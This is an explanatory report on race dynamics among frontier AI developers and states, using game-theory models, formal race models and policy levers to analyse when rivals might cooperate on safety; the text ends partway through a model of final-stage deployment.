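# Incentives for Companies and Countries to Cooperate in Developing Advanced AI

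## Race dynamics and the forms cooperation can take

A small number of competing companies and state projects, called frontier developers, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models of their time. The largest prize they compete for is transformative AI, meaning AI able to change economies and the balance of power on the scale of the industrial revolution. The first to develop it may gain a great deal of money, and perhaps power over everyone else. Race dynamics are the resulting pressure on each developer to move faster and take more risk because a rival might get there first. Policymakers who want rivals to cooperate need to know what kind of race it is, because a remedy that works in one kind can fail in another.

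In late 2026, three American companies lead the field. Anthropic and OpenAI hold the top two places on the index of test scores in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), with Google close behind, but Google comes first in the user votes reported in IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Gul (2026) argues in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that China has dozens of serious developers, while the United States has a few leading ones. However, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* puts Chinese models up to nine months behind.

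### Why competition cuts into safety

Safety work takes time and money. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists what it requires of a careful developer: better data, more testing, research into social effects, dropping projects that fail a safety bar, and delaying releases until there is evidence that the system is safe. In most industries a company recoups much of this, because customers avoid dangerous products, courts award damages and regulators impose fines. Askell and colleagues think these incentives are weaker for AI. Buyers cannot judge the safety of a neural network whose makers cannot fully explain its decisions. Much of the harm falls on people who are not customers. A company cannot pay more in damages than it owns, so it has little financial reason to care how far a catastrophe would exceed that sum. Regulators usually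 know less about the systems than the companies do.

If two rival companies are level and one shortens its testing by a month, it moves ahead, and the other can restore its chances only by cutting its own tests. They are then level again, but with two riskier systems. Askell and colleagues draw on a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues to describe this race to the bottom. They ask why the same thing hasn't happened in the drug industry, which also values speed to market. Their most plausible answer is that regulation and liability have set a minimum standard for drug safety. They don't blame competition as such. A price war also leaves companies worse off than a truce would, but customers mostly gain from it, whereas a safety race harms both the companies and the public.

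All this assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that it may not. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and wait for the rules to settle, and some business scholars think these advantages often outweigh those of being first. The race may also have no end, with rivals competing indefinitely to stay ahead, but the pressure persists as long as they remain close.

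The companies behave as if the lead matters. Mint's *How OpenAI lost its AI crown* reports that in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI had lost ground to Anthropic in tools for programmers, its sales staff were offering volume discounts, its executives were weighing price cuts, and some large investors were hedging by putting money into Anthropic. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the boom in generative AI might have come more slowly without the companies' rivalry. This is evidence that competition affects speed and that a delay would have been expensive, but it doesn't show that anyone skipped a safety test.

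### Two games with different remedies

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two simple models of this situation. In both, two developers, A and B, each decide whether to hold back and take the time needed for safety, or to race. Each cell below shows A's payoff first and B's second. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
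|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. So A races whatever B does, B reasons the same way, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. Assuring A that B will hold back doesn't help, because racing instead of holding back gains A 2 points if B holds back and only 1 if B races.

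Another version of the game changes one payoff for each player. Racing alone brings 2 instead of 5, perhaps because a hastily built system would probably fail and hurt its own maker.

| Assurance game | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now prefers to hold back if B does (3 against 2) and to race if B races (1 against 0). Both outcomes are stable, and which one the players reach depends on what they expect of each other. Suppose A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 3*p* to A, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so A holds back only if *p* is above one half. Two developers who would both prefer to go slowly will therefore race if each sees a 40 percent chance that the other will hold back, because holding back is then worth 1.2 and racing 1.4.

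In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation requires a change in the payoffs. Either the payoff for racing alone must fall from 5 to below 3, or the payoff for joint restraint must rise from 3 to above 5. A fine of 3 on anyone who races would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival does, so neither side would need to trust the other. If the rival held back, racing would bring 2 instead of 3, and if the rival raced, it would bring −2 instead of 0. But imposing the fine requires an authority over both players, and no one has such authority over both the United States and China. In the assurance game, the payoffs already favour joint restraint, but the players lack confidence that their rival will hold back. Inspections, published test results and a history of kept promises can provide that confidence.

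Repetition blurs the line between the two. Over many rounds, as Askell and colleagues point out, the threat of retaliation and the promise of reciprocity can give a prisoner's dilemma roughly the shape of an assurance game. Each side must be able to see what the other did last time, and there has to be a next time. A sudden leap in capability that settled the contest in one go would take that away. (Dynamic race models, which follow rivals move by move, treat such timing in detail.)

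Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, from July 2026, describes a situation in which AI may be safer if everyone slows down together, but whoever slows alone risks defeat. That description fits both tables, since a developer that slows alone earns 0 in each. The tables differ in whether a developer would race even if it were sure that its rivals were holding back. Public statements tend to suggest that developers would not. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework to slow development, and signatories said that competitive pressure kept any one company from slowing alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that pacing was in everyone's interest, and in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a call to pace frontier AI development.

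People in an assurance game would talk like this, but so would people in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by persuading the other to hold back and then racing. Actions that hurt a company's competitive position would be better evidence than words, but there are few clear examples. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, which it said put it at a serious competitive disadvantage, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*. But the pause followed a run of security failures, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI would hold back because a rival did.

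Between countries, beliefs about the payoffs may matter as much as the payoffs themselves. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. Qian argues that American fear of losing is greater than the measured gap warrants, so "get ahead first" can always be used as an objection to slowing down. If that is right, the two countries may be playing something closer to an assurance game than Washington believes. A counterargument is that a lead measured while everyone is developing AI at full speed is weak evidence of how long it would last once one side slowed.

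### OpenAI's promise and the five factors

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made an early and unusually concrete promise to cooperate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

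OpenAI's charter commits the company to stop competing with a value-aligned rival that is close to success and to help it instead. In principle, this removes the leader's strongest reason to cut corners, which is a competitor close behind. But OpenAI alone judges whether the rival is value-aligned and how close it is to success, no other company has to help a rival in this way, and the charter leaves the specifics to case-by-case agreements.

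It is unclear whether the promise still stands. The charter, including the clause, was on OpenAI's website in June 2026. In *Our principles*, published that April, Altman (2026) makes no such promise. He expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it goes further, which is much vaguer than stepping aside. In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, Desmarais (2026) concludes that OpenAI will no longer step aside. That goes a little beyond the text, since Altman neither mentions the charter nor withdraws the clause. Still, a rival deciding today how cautious to be would be unwise to count on the promise.

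The 2019 paper by Askell and colleagues, all three then at OpenAI, cites the clause and supplies the general theory behind it. They call the payoff from joint restraint *a*, from restraint the other side does not return *b*, from racing alone *c*, and from a race by both *d*. Holding back is then rational when

*p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p*·*c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*.

Each of their five factors changes one term. The industrial examples below come from OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary for general readers. The arithmetic starts from the assurance game above, where *p* has to exceed one half.

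- High trust is a higher *p*. Companies can earn it by showing what they spend on safety or by working out safety benchmarks together.
- Shared upside is a higher *a*. Raise it from 3 to 4 and a *p* above one third is enough.
- Low exposure is a higher *b*, so that a careful company loses less when others cheat. When the European Union required lead-free solder, manufacturers that complied had little to fear from any that didn't, because those could not sell there. Raising *b* from 0 to 0.5 also brings the threshold down to one third.
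- Low advantage is a lower *c*. A maker of USB connectors that departs from the standard ends up with a plug that fits almost nothing. Cutting *c* from 2 to 1 has the same effect on the threshold.
- Shared downside is a lower *d*: the worse a general race looks, the less tempting it is to join one. After the Three Mile Island accident the American nuclear industry set up and paid for its own inspectorate. Lowering *d* from 1 to 0.5 again gives one third.

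Askell and colleagues recommend four strategies: spread accurate beliefs about the risks and the chances of cooperation, work together on shared research problems, open AI development to more outside oversight, and reward adherence to high safety standards. These strategies are mild and suit an assurance game better than a prisoner's dilemma. The researchers also concede that treating companies as either cooperating or defecting is too crude, because real companies invest in safety to varying degrees, may underinvest without meaning to, and can disagree in good faith about whether someone has broken an agreement.

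### Forms of cooperation, from shallow to deep

Developers can cooperate by keeping to an agreed level of care while still competing for customers. Forms of cooperation differ in how much each party gives up and how much harm it could suffer if another party cheats.

Sharing safety information is the shallowest form of cooperation. A developer tells its rivals about an accident, a new kind of attack or a flaw in a testing method, which causes it some embarrassment and perhaps reveals a little about how its systems work. Joint safety research is a deeper form, in which developers pool staff and money to work on problems they all have. OpenAI suggested working on defences against faked media and on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system has a given property. Some companies will use the results without contributing, but that does the contributors little harm.

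Common standards constrain developers more, because a developer that fails the agreed test has to delay a product its customers are waiting for. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) describes a proposal from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a body that would test frontier models across the industry. Standards work better when a government backs them. Askell and colleagues note that the chemical industry's voluntary programme, Responsible Care, has a weaker reputation than the nuclear inspectorate, and suggest that this may be because a public regulator can punish nuclear operators.

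In a pacing agreement, developers agree to limit how fast capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. Altman, quoted in The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, insists that pacing does not mean stopping but accepts that it means going slower than one could. At this depth of cooperation, defection (breaking the agreement openly or in secret) becomes a serious danger to the other parties. A company gains little by hiding an accident report, but if it secretly keeps training while its rivals wait, it may gain a lead they can't close. Its gain grows with the detection lag, which is the time before the others find out.

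Parties that pool computing power put the chips they train on under shared control. This makes secret racing harder, since each party has fewer chips of its own to race with, but it also leaves them exposed if the pool breaks up. The deepest form of cooperation is a joint project, a single organisation in which several companies or states develop AI together and share control and results. A joint project ends the race among its members but not the race against outsiders, and it concentrates a great deal of power in one place, which Altman considers one of the two worst dangers of AI.

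### What policymakers can change

Governments can act on the players' choices in four ways.

| Lever | What it does in the games above | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the reward for cooperating | Joint restraint pays more than 3 | Subsidies, public contracts, benefit sharing (access to technology, computing power or profits, often in return for restraint) |
| Lower the gain from defecting | Racing alone pays less than 5 | Fines, liability for harm, loss of market access |
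| Cut the cost of reaching a deal | Lets the players agree on joint restraint at all | Antitrust safe harbour (a rule that protects a defined kind of cooperation between competitors from competition law), ready-made standards, a neutral host for talks |
| Make conduct visible | Gives each side grounds for a higher *p* and shortens the detection lag | Audits, incident reports, embedded evaluators (independent testers with lasting, employee-like access to a developer's internal systems) |

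Visibility and penalties depend on each other. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, seeing what the other side is doing doesn't remove the incentive to race unless racing is also penalized. If the two sides can't see each other's actions, a penalty deters only those who expect to get caught.

The difficulty of reaching a deal was a practical obstacle to cooperation in 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Amodei wants a US antitrust waiver before companies coordinate on pace. Altman has said that OpenAI can begin giving the public more assurance without one. Within days of that exchange, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI under the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrain trade. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, they allege an agreement to slow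 AI and base their complaint on the companies' own public statements. The suit may well fail, but it gives company lawyers a reason to object the next time an executive proposes to discuss pace with a competitor.

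## Models of when rivals race and when they hold back

Formal race models derive the payoffs of racing and restraint from factors a government might influence, such as the number of developers, the pace of safety research and the size of the winner's gain. Modelers choose most of the numbers, so the results aren't forecasts, but the models help identify which facts would decide whether rivals hold back.

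### Teams that trade safety for speed

The model behind Askell and colleagues' race to the bottom comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), in which *n* teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and *μ*, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

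Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team gains by changing its safety level alone. They do this three times, with different assumptions about what the teams know. For *μ* = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
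| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. But if each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than cutting corners, extra teams reduce the danger slightly. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race.

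How careful a team is also depends on what it knows about capabilities. A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability, including its own, sets its precautions for an average contest. A team that learns it is weak will rarely win by being careful, so it takes more risk. When every capability is public, the leader sets its safety level at its lead divided by *e*, which is just high enough to leave the runner-up no reason to undercut it. With *e* = 1, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.3 and a 70 percent chance of disaster, while a lead of 1 or more gives complete safety. With two teams and *μ* = 2, the lead is that large a quarter of the time, and all the risk comes from the other, closer races.

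Secrecy does not always make races safer. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied states racing to adopt a dangerous military technology and found that revealing rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, but those that discover they are close may race harder. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly increases the chance of victory. By this reasoning, publishing exact capability rankings would be riskiest among the leading American companies, which are nearly level.

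In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses once and can't respond to what the others do. Real developers watch one another for years, which changes the effect of information.

### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-maximizing firms would slow down without any government making them. At every moment, each firm picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or the preparedness of institutions, rises at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When it is above the threshold, both firms face the same risk of disaster, which can grow as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pausing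 above the threshold doesn't remove the risk immediately, because existing capabilities stay dangerous until the threshold catches up.

If a firm has capability *A* and its rival has capability *B*, the firm's profit at that moment is

exp(*αA* − *βB*), with *α* greater than *β* and both above zero.

If *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.3, one unit of progress by a firm raises its profit by 65 percent, and one unit by its rival lowers the firm's profit by 26 percent. If both advance by one unit, each earns 22 percent more, but each would still rather be ahead.

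Now let *g* = 0.5, measure time in years, and start both firms level on the threshold. If both pace themselves at speed 0.5, they stay on the threshold, run no risk, and increase profits at a rate of *g*(*α* − *β*) = 0.1, or 10 percent a year. If both race, profits grow at 20 percent a year, but the firms risk disaster. Racing adds (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) = 0.1 to the growth rate, so joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing when the risk of disaster is at least 0.1 a year. Because the actual risk may rise during the race, Fudenberg and Koh convert it into an "effective hazard", the constant risk that would give a race from the threshold the same value. If the firms discount future profits at 40 percent a year, pacing is worth 1/(0.4 − 0.1), or 3.3 times current annual profit. Racing is worth 1/(0.4 + 0.15 − 0.2), or 2.9 times, at an effective hazard of 0.15, and 4 times at 0.05.

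The line at 0.1 is also the lower of two cutoffs that determine how the firms behave in equilibrium. The upper cutoff is (1 − *g*)*α*, which is 0.25 here.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Below 0.1 | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.1 to 0.25 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Above 0.25 | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

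The upper cutoff is higher because a leader that stays on the threshold gives up more profit growth if its rival races (0.25 a year) than if both slow down (0.1 a year). Between the cutoffs, the firms are again in the assurance game, where each holds back only if it expects the other to.

Below the lower cutoff, the firms make more money when both race than when both slow down, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma and would gain nothing from an industry agreement. The public may still want them to slow down, since the firms in this model lose only their own profits in a disaster. To get that, a government would have to change the payoffs, for instance by making the firms bear some of the wider harm.

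Faster safety progress also favours pacing. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs drop to 0.04 and 0.1, so permanent racing is no longer stable at a constant risk of 0.15. But if the risk rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as capabilities. A leader that is already far above the threshold also keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long.

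Fudenberg and Koh then let firms hide their internal models until deployment. A firm that secretly races during a lag of *L* years gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival can respond. With a half-year lag and *g* = 0.5, the firm gains a lead of a quarter of a unit, which it keeps even if the rival then races. Between the cutoffs, pacing is therefore sustainable only if the lag is short enough. They suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the lag. Below the lower cutoff openness doesn't help, and above the upper cutoff pacing is sustainable whatever the lag.

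Information makes the race safer in Fudenberg and Koh's model but more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn whether a rival has kept to the agreed pace, and can retaliate if it hasn't. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how strong their rivals are but can't respond to anything those rivals do. A pacing agreement needs information about whether companies are keeping to the pace. It may be hard to get this without also revealing how strong they are, since an inspector who can verify a company's speed will also know roughly how capable its systems are.

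### How much of the race comes from the prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates a company's reasons for moving fast and quantifies each. In the model, three companies each choose what share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable during a "takeoff period". This period begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any of the companies wipes out the final stakes of all three.

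Gan's central quantity is a hurdle: how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a company accepts it. If one rule sets the same research share for everyone, the hurdle is just the discount rate *r*, which Gan puts at 0.25 percent a month. For each of *N* racing companies it is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

The first term is larger than *r* because a company counts only its own share of the danger it creates. With three companies, this raises the hurdle from 0.25 to 0.75 percent. The second term comes from the contest for commercial leadership. The prize, *π*, is half of the industry's final value, and *κ* measures how much arriving early improves a company's chance of winning it. Gan sets *κ* at 0.075, so a year's head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 2.5. The contest adds 7.5 percentage points, which brings the hurdle to about 8.3 percent, 33 times what it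 would be under a common rule.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Companies choose separately, but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Best common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Best common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The 18 months and the 75 percent come from judgments in a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability research and chose *κ* to produce that result, so the contest accounts for whatever part of that speed the model's other incentives don't explain. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it second closes only 39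 percent. The average is 65 percent, and it falls to 44 percent if the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead of 75. The prize clearly matters in this model, but none of these percentages is a measurement of the real industry. The best common rule is close to a complete halt in capability research. The 12-month version looks more like a pacing agreement that companies might sign, but it still leaves almost even odds of catastrophe.

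In the model, restraint by one company reduces the risk of catastrophe much less than a rule binding every company. If only one company cuts the share of its computing power used for capability research to the level the rule would set, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a drop 27 percent as large as the one the rule would bring. More companies make matters worse, raising the share from 11 percent with two companies to 95 percent with four, the most the model allows.

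Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six American companies signed in September 2026. Gan concludes that the Accord will not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed and each company still gains as much from going faster. The Accord could still reduce the danger by making companies do more safety work. In the model, raising the share of computing power that every company devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent. The companies respond by racing harder, which offsets part of the benefit. With a common rule on speed as well, the chance would be 4 percent.

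A drop of 21 points would be a large achievement for a voluntary agreement, even if it does not slow the race. Gan also doesn't model how well the audits work, or whether regular meetings would build the trust needed for a later agreement on speed. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle region, that trust could determine the outcome.

### The same race between two countries

Two models of competition between states seem to reach opposite conclusions. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, concludes that incentives will keep favouring acceleration until countries have ways to coordinate, based on a shared understanding of the risks. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far better than humans in virtually all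 economically relevant fields) can be in each state's own interest.

In the RAND model two countries choose between a baseline and an accelerated programme. One of them is certain to develop AGI. The first to do so receives *A* and the other receives *B*. A country that stays at the baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a shared cost *c* for the added danger. Accelerating against a cautious rival pays when

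(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 0.2. Accelerating alone is then worth an extra 0.3 × 60 = 18. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the shared cost is 10 and in an assurance game if it is 25. The gain from accelerating alone cannot exceed half the gap between *A* and *B*, so a shared cost above that rules out a prisoner's dilemma.

However large the loss *c*, mutual acceleration remains stable. Once one country accelerates, both incur *c* anyway, and holding back would only reduce the other's chance of coming first. Abraham and colleagues also consider a version with many rounds, where AGI may arrive in any round. In this version, cooperation is easier if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and restraint brings large benefits in the meantime. A government that expects AGI within a few years is less likely to think these conditions hold.

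In Roussel and colleagues' model, the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if the winner raced and zero if it paused to work on safety. They set the value of a safe win at 1 and measure the harm from a catastrophe, *C*, on the same scale. The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything. For two equally capable states, their formulas give the following thresholds.

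| Assumptions | Both race if *C* is below | Either outcome is stable between | Both pause if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little technical uncertainty | 1.6 | 1.6 and 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more technical uncertainty | 0.8 | 0.8 and 2.2 | 2.2 |
| *W* = 0.7, little technical uncertainty | 0.8 | 0.8 and 5.9 | 5.9 |

In every row of the table, a government should pause whatever its rival does if it thinks losing control of AI would be ten times as bad as a safe win would be good. This never happens in RAND's model, where pausing alone achieves nothing because one reckless country is enough to impose the full cost on both. In the table's first row, a state that pauses while its rival races still wins 18 percent of the time, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15 to about 12 percent. If *C* is high enough, that reduction outweighs the state's lower chance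 of winning.

Which assumption fits better depends on where the danger comes from. If only the first superintelligence matters, a careful state might make the world safer by building it first. If the loser can keep building its own dangerous system, RAND's assumption is closer to the truth, and Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves this case out. Their model is also generous to a moratorium, because if both states pause, they lose nothing and one of them still reaches superintelligence safely. A ban with no end date would prevent both from reaching it.

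If one state has an advantage of 0.2 in the winner-takes-all case with little uncertainty, where racing itself is worth 0.15 on the same scale, it pauses regardless of its rival once *C* passes 1.4, but the laggard keeps racing until *C* reaches 3.6. Between those values, the leader's pause gives the laggard a chance to overtake it. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) are more hopeful about laggards in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. In their model, where waiting lets states learn how to reduce the risks, a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. If the United States leads and China follows, much therefore depends on how hostile China is and how close it thinks it can get.

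The two papers also differ over what governments currently believe. Roussel and colleagues think governments are coming to see a loss of control as more harmful, and cite expert statements, opinion polls, the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park and the safety institutes that followed. Most of that evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and governments don't necessarily share the public's worry. Abraham and colleagues cite the White House's July 2025 action plan, *Winning the Race*, which stresses national leadership in AI. Neither paper estimates how harmful Washington or Beijing thinks losing control would be. Two of Roussel's co-authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it is safe. That doesn't affect the paper's mathematics, but it is a reason to be careful with its claim about how governments'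 views are changing.

### Whether winning pays

Advocates of racing think the winner's gain is very large. After the Future of Life Institute called for the ban in October 2025, James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, pointed to Alibaba, a Chinese company whose chief executive had announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues quote him as writing that a moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China".

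This is a strong objection to one country stopping by itself. In RAND's model, the best reply to an accelerating rival is always to accelerate, and in Gan's, a single company's restraint achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would. The objection is weaker against a mutual moratorium, under which China would stop too. Alibaba's plan is evidence of what a Chinese company does while American companies are racing, but it is little evidence of what China would do under an agreement it could check.

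The claim that the advantage is "enormous" also needs support. The incentive to race depends on *A* − *B*, the difference between coming first and coming second. RAND's report lists influence over standards, new markets, strategic leverage and military power, and cites an estimate that AI could be worth $17.1 to $25.6 trillion a year to the world economy. That estimate is a total for all countries, and a country that buys or copies the technology a year later may still collect much of it. The military argument is harder to dismiss, because a lead of a few months could matter greatly if it allowed one state to disarm the other.

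Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum challenge the assumption that winning the race brings a decisive advantage in *Against Racing to AGI* (2025). (Dung is also one of Roussel's co-authors.) If they are right, rivals have much less reason to race. With two evenly matched states and little technical uncertainty, lowering *W* from 1 to 0.7 halves how bad a catastrophe must be for a mutual pause to be stable. Below about 0.39, a mutual pause is stable even if catastrophe is no worse than total defeat. Companies respond similarly in Gan's model, where halving the prize's share of the industry's value cuts capability research from 50 to 8 percent of computing power and the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent.

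They also don't have to prove that dominance is impossible. If a state thinks there is an even chance that the winner takes everything and an even chance that *W* is only 0.3, it should act as if *W* were 0.65, which puts the threshold for a stable mutual pause at about 0.7 instead of 1.6. But governments act on their own estimates, and one that is convinced the winner takes all will race at costs that would persuade a more sceptical one to stop. No race to transformative AI has yet ended, so there is no outcome to show which of them is right. A government can try to reduce the stakes without settling that question. A credible promise that the loser will share in the benefits raises *B* and makes holding back more attractive, whether or not the winner would dominate.

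## Models of payments, taxes and sharing as incentives to cooperate

A promise to share the benefits of winning slows a race only if the likely loser believes it. Promises of money are hard to believe because a winner may have no reason to keep paying. Some researchers therefore propose that the leader share its technology gradually instead. Governments could also tax rapid development, penalize carelessness or subsidize safety work. Each of these measures can make matters worse under some conditions.

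### Technology in return for restraint

In *The IAEA Solution*, a draft paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask when a leading state would share technology to keep a lagging one out of the race. In each period of their model, a state can pay for research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that hurts both states. Every discovery is useful to a state that has it, and more useful if the other state doesn't. Each one also has a small chance of being transformative AI. The first state to reach transformative AI gains in every later period, and the other loses.

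Under the deal, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader discovers something new, it gives the laggard one of its older discoveries, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, both return to racing permanently. The leader is sure to finish first, and the laggard gets technology without paying for the research. Accidents are half as frequent as when both states do research, because only one is experimenting. This figure depends on the assumption that technology the leader has already tested is safe for the laggard to use.

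Whether the two sides would accept the deal depends on how many discoveries the laggard is behind. In one numerical example, they agree only if the gap is exactly two. A laggard one discovery behind would rather try to overtake, and a leader three ahead would rather keep its discoveries to itself. The loser of the race loses 4 per period in that example. If the loss is only 1, the laggard would accept a deal at any gap, but the leader never offers one because it has less to fear from a race. Lower stakes can therefore prevent this deal, even though they make restraint easier in most race models.

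The outcome also depends on how much ordinary discoveries are worth. If they are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without being paid. If they are worth a great deal, there is no deal, however far behind the laggard is. AI systems well short of transformative already earn a lot of money, so the second case can't be ruled out.

Paying the laggard in cash can fail where sharing technology works. A laggard that takes money and does no research falls further behind each year, until it is no longer a threat and the leader can stop paying. The laggard foresees this and plans to start racing before that point, so the leader plans to stop paying earlier still, and this reasoning repeats until the deal fails from the start. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to honour the deal. Stafford and Trager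 find this advantage when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably far off, though in some other cases only cash works.

The deal can work without perfect information. In one extension, the laggard can do research secretly, but it still prefers to keep the deal if transformative AI is far away or accidents are likely or severe. In another, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares one piece of technology on each of several fixed dates. This arrangement can collapse even if nobody cheats, because a leader with a run of bad luck may have nothing left to share, and the laggard can't distinguish this from a broken promise.

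The shared technology could help the laggard to race. Even if the gap stays constant, the laggard keeps moving closer to transformative AI, and a leader that makes this bargain with five states brings all five closer. If the leader shares enough to close the gap, the result could be worse, because some laggards in the model by Stafford and colleagues use a risky technology only once they catch up. Stafford and Trager acknowledge studies that found states were more likely to seek nuclear weapons if they had received civilian nuclear help, although one of those studies also found that joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

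Much therefore depends on what the leader shares. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) argue that the security risks of cooperating on AI safety vary by area. A medical application or a method for testing models seems a better payment than the techniques used to train a frontier model. But a payment that is less useful for racing also does less to preserve the laggard's threat to resume racing, and that threat holds the leader to the agreement.

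### A share of the prize

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models the last stage of a race, when two developers decide whether to deploy an AI that may be unsafe. Suppose deployment costs 1, the AI has a 90 percent chance of being safe, and each developer would lose 10 in a catastrophe, whoever caused it. A safe AI is worth 2, and the winner keeps all of it.

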